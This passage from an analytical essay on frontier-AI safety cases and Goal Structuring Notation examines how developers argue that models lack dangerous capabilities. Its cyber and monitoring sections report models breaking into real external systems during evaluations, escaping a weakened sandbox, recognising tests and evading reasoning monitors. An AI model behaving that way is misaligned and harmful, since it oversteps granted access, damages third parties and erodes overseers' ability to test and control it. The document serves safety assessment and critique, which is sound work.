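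If the objector used the study about notes to challenge the discovery report, the developer could repeat the tests, get the same result and declare the objection answered, even though the gap in the reasoning would remain. Three goals support G6 together, and SCSC treats an inference from several goals as indivisible, so the objector can't challenge just one of the arrows. They first have to insert a strategy, such as "Argument by 100 separate attempts at each task", and then challenge the strategy.

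One analyst's success would not have defeated G3, because C7 defines "cannot" as a chance of at most 5%. If the true rate were 5%, four or more of 20 analysts would succeed less than 2% of the time.

The author can also dispute a challenge. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. But Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a setup error gave the model more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Someone defending the prediction could use the error to dispute the Challenges link, since the runs are genuine but the test was easier than planned. That would preserve only the narrow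 claim that the model may be unable to get in from outside. AISI treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

SCSC lets experts judge how far a defeat spreads up the diagram, and asks authors to record their reasons in the accompanying text. In one of its examples, a challenge defeats a strategy and leaves the goal above without support, but the experts still think that goal is true. The gsn2x software reports a problem whenever an element is marked as defeated but nothing challenges it directly, so an author who extended a defeat from G6 up to G3 would get an error message even though the standard allows this.

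### "The model can" and "we cannot rule it out"

The first big inability claims to fail were about biology. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which its policy required for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out this ability, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not established that Opus 4 had it. In July 2025 OpenAI similarly took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" in biology and chemistry, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

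A proxy task may be much easier than the real activity, so passing it doesn't show that a model has the dangerous capability. But once models begin to pass, the developer can no longer use the task to argue that they lack it.

The two situations look different in a goal structure:

| | The model has the capability | The developer cannot rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| What the challenge hits | The goal "The model cannot do X" | The test results or the inference from them |
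| Where the defeated mark goes | On that goal | On a lower goal, a solution or a strategy |
| State of the goal "The model cannot do X" | False | Undeveloped |
| Effect of better tests | They cannot restore it | They might restore it |

The hollow diamond, which marks undeveloped goals, is the accurate symbol for the goal in the right-hand case. A cross would overstate what anyone knows. Leaving the goal unmarked would be worse, since a reader would assume that it still had support.

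Whether a goal is false or only unsupported matters less for the release decision than for what the developer does next. Reviewers of a safety case presume that a system is unsafe, so they can't rely on either kind of goal, and both companies added safeguards without waiting to find out which kind they had. The distinction does affect further testing, because harder tests are worth running only if it is still unclear whether the model has the capability.

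By late 2026 both companies had concluded that their models could give this level of help. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had what it calls CB-1 capabilities, meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reported this in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. In November, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol met its High threshold. A goal that warranted a diamond in 2025 should therefore now be marked with a cross.

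### Cyber thresholds in 2026

Developers conceded more about cybersecurity in a few months than they had about biology in a year. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores, and the company did not make the model generally available. It gave later Mythos models to vetted organisations and released the same model to the public, with stronger safeguards, under the name Fable.

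OpenAI went further in November and placed both GPT-6.2 models at Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives some of the evidence. On recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The security firm Irregular reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems.

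In Irregular's tests, no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. A developer that wanted to keep claiming inability could have based the claim on those 15 failures. OpenAI didn't, which is consistent with the arithmetic in Model M's argument. Even if the challenges were independent and a fair sample of hardened targets, 15 failures would leave an upper bound of 18% on the success rate.

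### Break-ins during tests

In 2026 there was also direct evidence of what some models could do outside a test. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into real external systems during cyber evaluations. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

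*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a separate case. During an AISI test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. AISI says no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was real and unrelated to the test, the attack rate did not fall.

Against a goal such as "The model cannot break into real systems on its own", incidents like these are stronger counter-evidence than any test score. They involved real systems, so a defender of the goal cannot give the usual reply that real systems are harder than exercises. The defender also cannot object that testers had switched off safeguards, because an inability claim is supposed to hold without them. The defender can still dispute how much the incidents disprove, since a break-in at one organisation does not show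 that the model could break into a well-guarded power company.

Anthropic was no longer claiming that these models were bad at hacking, so there was no inability goal about cyber misuse for the incidents to defeat. The incidents weaken arguments about autonomy more. Model M's autonomy team needed a goal that the model cannot obtain computers by breaking into servers, and a goal like that would be very hard to defend for a model that had entered outside systems unaided.

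Inability arguments also rest on an unstated assumption that testing is safe. Testers do all they can to make the model succeed, which is harmless with Model M but may not be with a model that might pass. The safety case for such a model needs another goal, "Testing cannot affect systems outside the test environment", supported by evidence about network connections.

Anthropic has since reported better behaviour. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This supports a claim about what the model tends to do, but it is evidence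 against a claim of inability, since 3.1% of 1,800 is about 56 escapes. The new models also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested, which makes even the claim about tendencies less secure.

### A threshold that a forecast can cross

The third domain is AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the threshold for automated research and development in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. The company also reaches it if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier pace, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain.

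The claim that nobody had crossed this threshold weakened over seven months:

- **April.** According to *Overview*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic held the claim with less confidence than ever. Its benchmark trend had steepened by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where one placed the bend, but it credited human research.
- **August.** The company reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2.
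- **5 November.** METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had seen private data, published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the line, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.
- **9 November.** In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, and called the assessment uncertain.
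- **10 November.** In a securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold on the basis of what it expected from future models.

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall pace. In GSN they would be two goals with different contexts. Without a stated context, the claim "The research threshold has not been reached" would be true or false depending on which document the reader consulted.

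The dispute about the November figure is about the burden of proof. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration as 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and points out that 32 of 100 refits of the trend reached 2 or more. On the best estimate, the pace had not doubled, but Model M's argument requires the upper bound to be below the limit, so the inability claim had lost its support. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate as 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

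Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could help competitors go faster too. In a public goal structure, METR's counter-claim would appear with most of its solutions missing. Under SCSC's rule, a challenge without evidence is incomplete, so readers have to decide whether METR's access and independence are an adequate substitute for the missing evidence.

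### What developers still say their models cannot do

The inability claims that remain are about much higher levels of ability than Model M's. OpenAI's findings come from its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), much of which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) adds an outside assessment of biology capabilities.

| Domain | Claim in November 2026 | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
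|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mythos 5.2 cannot functionally replace rare expert talent (CB-2) | Expert teams using the model produced no highly feasible plan | Mowshowitz asks what score would have counted as reaching it |
| Biology | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are at High, below Critical | OpenAI's tests for Critical; SecureBio found no distinct step change | Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra |
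| Cyber | Mythos 5.2 cannot run cyber operations completely and autonomously (Tier 2) | It solved 341 of 869 tasks on ExploitGym, some of them impossible | It has nearly reached the maximum on another test, ExploitBench |
| AI research | Mythos 5.2 cannot replace Anthropic's research staff | METR thinks full automation unlikely | It solves most of a set of tasks that each represent about a month of academic work |
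| AI research | GPT-6.2 Sol is below High for self-improvement | OpenAI's tests for High | Astra, released the same day, reaches High |

OpenAI has no cyber row because GPT-6.2 is already at its highest level. Anthropic's Tier 2 and OpenAI's Critical are different thresholds, so the companies don't contradict each other. But a reader who saw only "threshold reached" and "threshold not reached" would probably think one model was much weaker at hacking, so each argument needs a context that defines its threshold.

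As models pass the older tests, developers have to invent harder ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI, which calls the test exploratory, used 21 unpublished results from seven academics so that the model could not have read the answers. With a sample this small, a few lucky guesses could change the score substantially.

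### One finding redrawn in GSN

The CB-2 finding is detailed enough to draw in Goal Structuring Notation. Teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on one of two research scenarios, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored their reports. The table shows which elements of a complete argument appear in the findings that Mowshowitz quotes and which do not.

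| Element | Statement | In the quoted findings? |
|---|---|---|
| BG1 | Mythos 5.2 cannot functionally replace the rare experts whom novel weapons require | Yes |
| BS1 | Argument by the results of expert teams using the model | Yes |
| BG2 | No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Yes |
| BG3 | Mythos 5.2 misjudges novelty and the importance of technical details | Yes |
| BSn1 | Results of the expert exercise | Yes |
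| BG4 | A model that could replace such experts would raise a report above a stated score | No |
| BG5 | The scenarios are no harder than the work they stand for | No |
| BG6 | The teams got the best out of the model | No |
| BCSn1 | Teams' reports of significant operational issues | Yes |

Claims BG4 and BG5 connect the exercise to weapons. Without them, a score of 3 shows only that the reports were weak. Writing down BG4 would also answer Mowshowitz's question, because Anthropic would have to choose the score before the next model takes the test.

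The last row is counter-evidence from the developer itself. The teams had trouble with the product and its tools, which Anthropic notes was not necessarily the model's fault, so a better setup might have produced higher scores. A reviewer would naturally raise this challenge against BG6, but if the diagram omits BG6, they can only raise it against the whole strategy.

BG3 is the most useful part of the finding because it explains the failure, which a low score alone does not. It attributes the failure to poor judgement about what is new and what matters, and testers can check whether later models still have that weakness.

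The same exercise is strong evidence that the model helps below the CB-2 level. In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, which is about seven and a half times the 16 hours allowed if a working day is eight hours. The estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. A goal that Mythos 5.2 "gives experts no significant help" would therefore fail on the same evidence that supports BG1.

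### Keeping the argument up to date

Model M's argument covers six months, but a newer model released in that time can undermine it. Anthropic alone published system cards for at least five models between April and November 2026. Users who can fine-tune Model M could train it on a stronger model's answers. That would defeat assumption A1, that non-experts have no better data than the testers had, even if Model M's developer changed nothing.

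A developer that releases models often can avoid building a new argument from scratch each time by comparing each model with the last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 does this, reporting that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. In GSN, the new argument would cite Fable 5's claims as away goals and add a goal about the comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts this logic but objects that models have reached the maximum score on the autonomy tests, leaving Anthropic to rely on impressions. A test cannot show which of two models is more capable if both get full marks.

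Small increases in capability can also add up. If reviewers accept each new model because it is at most 10% more capable than the previous one, the fifth new model can be 61% more capable than the original. A related problem arises with the Mythos 5.2 card, where Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic updated its alignment argument claim by claim. Stronger covert abilities weakened two supporting claims and the two claims above them, but Anthropic considered its conclusions overdetermined, meaning that they had more support than they needed. Mowshowitz worries that this method encourages people to dismiss each marginal change. GSN does not help much, because it can mark a claim as defeated but not as weakened. An author could add a context to each weakened goal that records how much support it has lost since the first version.

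*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes making part of this upkeep automatic. It borrows from self-driving cars the idea of a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a limit that its author attaches to a particular claim. When the measurement passes the limit, software flags the claim and everything that depends on it, and people then revise the argument. For Model M, suitable triggers might be:

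- the cost of 100 attempts falls below $500, which affects C4 and G5;
- public scaffolding raises the score on the tuning tasks from 15% to 20%, which affects G10;
- someone confirms that a non-expert used Model M to break into a real system, which affects G3 and G4.

Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the system on the published cyber template. This fairly tests whether they can link measurements to claims, but not whether the warnings would come in time, because a template has no users or successors.

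Zero Energy suggests that some indicators would give little warning. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the network, while GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 uninterrupted runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A count of completed runs would have jumped from zero to 100% between two tested models. Measuring how far into the network each model got would probably have given more warning. Anthropic concedes the same weakness in its filing, where it says that much of its measurement of research speed "is derived from lagging indicators".

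Events outside the company can also be a reason to reopen the argument. Engadget reports that after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A developer whose inability argument is that old should at least reopen it.

### What replaces a failed branch

The developer usually replaces the inability argument with an argument from safeguards. A contract module lets the developer do this without rewriting the top claim. Often the developer also keeps an inability claim about a higher level of capability. For Anthropic's models, the claim that biological risk is acceptable now depends on two goals, that safeguards keep people with basic training from getting CB-1 help and that the model cannot give CB-2 help to anyone. The second goal matters more for vetted biologists, because approved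 organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards than Fable (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The argument for the safeguards can also depend on inability. When Fable 5.2 blocks a risky request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology). To show that this is safe, the developer has to argue that the older model either can't give the dangerous help or refuses to. Arguing that it can't requires proxy tasks and elicitation for the older model too.

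Evidence for a safeguards branch comes from attempts to break the safeguards. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that breaking its cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company has completed an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers. The company aimed for the system to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. That is a demanding comparison, but failed attacks can never rule out that the next attacker may have an idea that none of the others had.

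Safeguards can also get worse from one version to the next. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers switched off and found that the model itself rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, whereas earlier models had refused more often. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers had masked the change in the model. If a goal structure had only the goal "Safeguards block screening evasion", that goal would have stayed true the whole time, so each layer needs its own goal and test.

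Monitoring depends even more directly on inability. A developer that relies on reading a model's written reasoning to catch sabotage has to claim that the model cannot deceive the monitor. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can, for now, still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The claim that the model cannot evade the monitor requires the same kinds of support as G3, but it is harder to test because the ability being tested is the ability to hide things from testers.

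## Does drawing the argument in GSN make it better?

People who recommend GSN expect it to expose gaps in an argument and help readers find the claim they disagree about. Before GSN, safety cases were written almost entirely as narrative text, according to the University of York. SCSC expects an explicit structure to improve understanding among developers, assessors and regulators, which should lead to better debate and quicker agreement. Two reviewers who read the Model M case in prose might know only that one finds it convincing and the other doesn't. With the diagram, they might discover that they differ only over G8, the claim that no proxy task is harder than its real counterpart, and could then ask for a study to settle it.

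But putting an argument into GSN does not make it true, so SCSC calls critical review essential and particularly recommends looking for counter-arguments.

### What studies have found

Researchers have hardly tested these benefits. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They work at York, where GSN began, so they had no obvious motive to say this. They found little serious research on whether the money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. The main review relied on published literature and on what practitioners said about their own work. Better evidence is hard to get because companies keep their safety cases confidential and no manager will pay to build the same system twice, with and without a safety case. Habli and colleagues still think there are many sensible reasons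 to expect safety cases to help.

There is even less evidence about notation. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people with experience of real safety cases and similar arguments. (Barrett and colleagues' figures on attitudes to quantitative methods come from these interviews.) Seventeen had used a structured notation such as GSN, and four spoke negatively of such notations. One participant said that a structured argument had connected safety evidence previously spread over hundreds of pages. Another complained that the notations add unnecessary things, such as context and solutions, to what should be just premises and reasoning.

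Diemert and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, and their participants had worked in assurance for an average of 16 years. People who found these arguments useless may have already left the field. The researchers also asked practitioners what they thought of the notation, not whether they found more faults in arguments when using it. Earlier surveys have the same limitation. In a 2018 survey, nine practitioners found assurance cases useful for communication but reported trouble with their size, with tools and with finding people with the right skills.

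All 19 participants relied on some kind of review, but only five described checking each step of the reasoning, which a GSN diagram is supposed to make easier. One of them warned that looking at every step is laborious. Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial argument with about 500 elements. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each element would need about 83 hours to check the argument once.

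Researchers have compared diagrams with text in neighbouring fields. In *Text vs graphs in argument analysis*, 20 people analysed political debates with text editors and graph editors, and each kind had advantages. *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models* (Volden-Freberg and Erdogan, 2019) gave two groups the same kind of threat model, with either graphical or written notes about risk. Both groups understood the models equally well, but the group with graphical notes spent 23% less time on each task. Neither experiment used GSN or asked people to find a flaw in a safety argument. If GSN saved a similar amount of time, someone reviewing the argument about Model M could check more steps in a day but might be no better at recognising a bad one.

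The most direct evidence about finding faults comes from one company, BlackBerry QNX. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) describes the safety arguments for an operating system it made. Between 2010 and 2016 the company prepared six of these arguments in GSN, each with a second version as a Bayesian network, and all six satisfied the auditors. In 2018 its engineers kept GSN but added a method called eliminative induction, in which they listed every reason the system might be unsafe and then tried to eliminate each one. They found more than 20 problems not identified in the earlier arguments. The company sent the certification body 13 requests for permission to fix problems over time.

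One problem concerned a rule that programmers run an automatic check on every change to the code. When engineers asked whether people followed the rule, programmers said yes, and a random audit supported their answer. When the engineers instead asked for any time someone had not followed it, some programmers said they did not always publish new results after revising a change. This had worried them for some time, but nobody had given them a chance to mention it.

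Hobbs's account has no comparison group, and a seventh round of scrutiny might have found some of the problems without a new method. He says ordinary audits could have found every example he gives. But six rounds of GSN had not found them, so drawing the argument was not enough. Model M's developer could change its question in the same way Hobbs describes. Instead of asking testers whether elicitation was thorough, it could ask each of them to name a run that might have succeeded with a different prompt.

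Testing GSN directly for inability arguments would take little work compared with running the evaluations. Researchers could take one argument, remove G8, add a test of the wrong model version as evidence, and give half the reviewers a diagram and the other half the same content in prose. Developers would learn more from the number of faults each group found than from another survey of opinions.

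### The Nimrod and paper safety

The best-known failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, commissioned by the government, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger.

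*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) summarises what went wrong. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the work to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. None of the personnel at the Nimrod's base took part, and few knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed XV230. According to passages of the review in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to fill in.

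Haddon-Cave complains that a GSN diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy because its author starts with the goal that the system is safe. He also complains that the diagrams grow too complicated, and says he has seen some that were yards long. He repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, who developed much of GSN, that colourful linked diagrams dazzle people into overconfidence and that the number of boxes doesn't measure an argument's quality.

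Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. According to the review, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. He wanted the Ministry to keep the method but make the documents short, write them in-house and involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues propose a different kind of risk case, which argues that a system is dangerous. If the Ministry rejected Haddon-Cave's kind, Feakins and colleagues' objection to the AI proposal has little force.

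AI developers already write their arguments in-house, so the most relevant part of the Nimrod case is the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. A company whose last five models caused no catastrophe may treat the argument for the sixth as a formality. GSN does not prevent this. The developer could copy every element of Model M's diagram from the previous model's, and the result would look as complete as a new analysis.

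### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies in asking people to argue that a system is safe, which is how she defines a safety case in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Because of confirmation bias, people who have to make such an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence against it. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

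GSN could make confirmation bias worse, since the six-step method starts with the conclusion. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the choice of notation affects the structure of a safety argument. Hobbs cites it in a later paper as only "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias.

The most detailed reply is *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, by Peter Wilkinson, who worked for Britain's offshore regulator after the Piper Alpha disaster and later designed much of Australia's system. He accepts the point about bias but says that regulators in both countries deal with it by challenging each safety case rigorously. He also disputes Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He says that she gives no source for it and that the published North Sea figures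 don't support it. He cites a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore regulations had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case.

Wilkinson's remedy depends on reviewers who resist being persuaded by the argument they are reviewing. In a 2014 exchange on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae reported Leveson's suggestion that a safety case leads the regulator into the same mindset as the people who wrote it. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer badly from the same bias, but neither he nor Rae offered data.

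Few reviewers of frontier AI have the powers of an offshore regulator. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, a collection of expert opinions, includes a list by Buhl and colleagues of what governments would need to do, such as appointing a body that could receive safety cases securely and then building up enough expertise to review them. That body would compete with the companies it reviewed for the same small group of specialists.

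Leveson draws a comparison with the US Navy's nuclear submarines, which must meet detailed rules. Wilkinson replies that such rules suit a small number of similar vessels under one operator, while offshore platforms differ in design, equipment and ownership. Like the Navy's submarines, frontier AI has few operators, but its models change every few months.

GSN's dialectic extension is meant to counter confirmation bias. Of the 19 practitioners in Diemert and colleagues' study, 12 had used defeaters or similar challenges, and they generally found them valuable, but they had no rule for when to stop looking for new ones. Some also worried that leaving answered challenges in the final diagram would invite criticism from readers who did not know the method. In an inability argument, the author should leave answered challenges in. For example, a reviewer might object that better scaffolding could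 let Model M solve the tasks, and new tests might rebut the objection. The same objection might succeed against Model M's successor, so the successor's developer needs to know that someone raised it.

### Is failure to find an ability evidence that it is missing?

In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, based partly on a survey of real arguments. It includes arguing from ignorance, or treating a claim as true because nobody has shown it to be false. Every inability argument risks this fallacy, since its evidence is a series of failures to find the capability. An example is "Nobody has got Model M to hack a server, so it can't."

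Failing to find an ability is good evidence that a model lacks it if the search would probably have found it had it been there. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that Model M has the ability. If the tests would detect the ability in 95% of models that have it, and never in models that lack it, a negative result lowers the chance to about 5%. If they would detect it in only 20% of models that have it, the same result lowers the chance only to about 44%. The test report could be identical in both cases, so the strength of the evidence depends on claims about how well the tests detect the ability.

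In Model M's argument, G8 and G10 are those claims, about task difficulty and elicitation quality. In any inability diagram, reviewers can look for a goal that claims the tests would have revealed the ability. If there is no such goal, the author is arguing from ignorance. The expert exercise for Mythos 5.2 had this gap when redrawn in GSN, because the published findings did not include a score that a sufficiently capable model would have reached.

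This is probably the strongest practical reason to draw an inability argument. But the notation doesn't require an author to include the goal, and software cannot detect that it is missing. A reviewer who knows the fallacy could find the same gap in prose.

Patrick Graydon, who later co-wrote the NASA review of confidence calculations, found a fault in the notation itself. He argued in 2014 that the definitions of GSN's context element allow several interpretations, so that readers could be confident in a system's safety because they had misunderstood the claim. Context C4 in Model M's argument, that the user makes up to 100 attempts at one target, has two possible readings:

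- It limits the claim. G1 is then only about users who stop at 100 attempts, and it can be true even if more persistent users succeed.
- It describes the world. G1 is then about all technical non-experts, and the developer needs evidence that they really do stop at 100.

A developer could defend G1 on the first reading while the public understood it on the second. SCSC has partly resolved this. Version 3 says that a context defines or constrains the scope of a claim, which favours the first reading of C4. But it also says that a contextual statement makes an assertion, so a reader may still wonder whether a context such as "List of risk models" implies that the list is complete. The author can avoid the problem by beginning C4 with "This argument covers only users who" and making any factual claim about users a separate goal.

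### The dispute over safety cases for frontier AI

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases start from a finished model, and they also dispute the usual reason for writing them. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to industries such as aviation, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this reasoning works only if the researchers also use those industries' methods. Otherwise, they say, the researchers should call the result something else.

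The point is fair but awkward for both sides. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote this critique and also the York paper that calls the evidence for safety cases poor. If nobody has measured how well the method works in aviation, copying it more faithfully doesn't guarantee success either.

Their complaint about notation is weaker. They say that *Safety case template for frontier AI* misses a core aspect of safety case notation because evidence supports the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks with no argument in between. The template uses CAE, and Adelard lets authors omit the argument when the step is obvious. GSN also permits an arrow from a goal straight to a solution, so the diagram breaks no rule of either notation. Its fault is that this step is not obvious, since plans for responding to a new attack do not show that the model cannot carry one out.

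In March 2025, Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at AISI argued that writing and reviewing safety cases would help companies keep many of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Feakins and colleagues credit them with discussing steps taken during development but object that they divide the work into parts, such as a separate "pretraining safety case". Division becomes a problem if nobody argues how the parts fit together, but it can't be a problem by itself, because York's own modular GSN divides arguments too. Feakins and colleagues also criticise Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. This objection is more persuasive, because a careless company can do more harm with a capable model than with a weak one.

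York researchers also published a broader alternative in 2025, the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. It covers a whole AI system in its social setting, whether the AI is a narrow tool or a general-purpose model, and considers issues such as privacy and fairness alongside safety. An inability claim could be one part of it. Placing the claim in this broader argument would help a developer explain why it matters, but would not help anyone judge whether Model M failed a test because it lacked the ability.

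In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposes that companies publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A risk report would compile all the significant evidence about catastrophic risk at a company, including safety incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and risks that the company can't rule out. It would not have to reach a conclusion about how large the risk is.

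Greenblatt expects safety cases to harm researchers' thinking because their task would be to argue that a model is safe. He thinks most companies would release the model even without a good argument, which would increase the pressure on researchers to conclude that it is safe. His January 2025 post, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, considers arguments that the existential risk from a company is at most perhaps 0.25% over its lifetime. He doubts that companies could produce such arguments if powerful AI arrived within about four years.

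Greenblatt raises the main counterargument himself. A lack of evidence counts against release in a safety case, because the company has failed to show that its model is safe, but in a risk report it might look like a reason to go ahead. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases and that few people would act on the faults. He suggests that a company could write a safety case and include it in the risk report, along with criticism of the safety case.

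A reader of the Redwood Research blog replied that the document's name would make little difference, since a company reluctant to discuss extreme dangers would leave them out whatever the document was called. Feakins and colleagues think that Greenblatt is criticising only the AI version of safety cases, and that a proper safety case already involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

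Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 paper that set out the inability argument, now partly agrees with Greenblatt. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, he says writing for publication is more work than it's worth, and risk reports are the better approach for now. But he says thinking about safety cases taught him how AI risks might be reduced. For instance, it led him to consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. If he is right, much of the benefit of drawing an argument comes before anyone else reads it.

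Greenblatt's suggestion of including one document in the other would suit inability claims well. The burden of proof is clearest in a goal structure, because an unsupported goal leaves everything above it unsupported. In a long report, readers might miss the same gap among hundreds of paragraphs. A diagram of about 20 goals, with its challenges, would fill only a page or two of a risk report, leaving the rest for incidents and evidence that don't fit in the diagram.

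### Who asks for these arguments

Diemert and colleagues list standards and regulations that require some kind of assurance case for cars, railways, nuclear power, defence, and oil and gas. Twelve of their 19 participants said that compliance was a reason for writing an assurance case. Reviewers' expectations can also determine the notation. BlackBerry QNX used GSN because outside auditors expected and accepted it, and made its Bayesian version to convince its own engineers.

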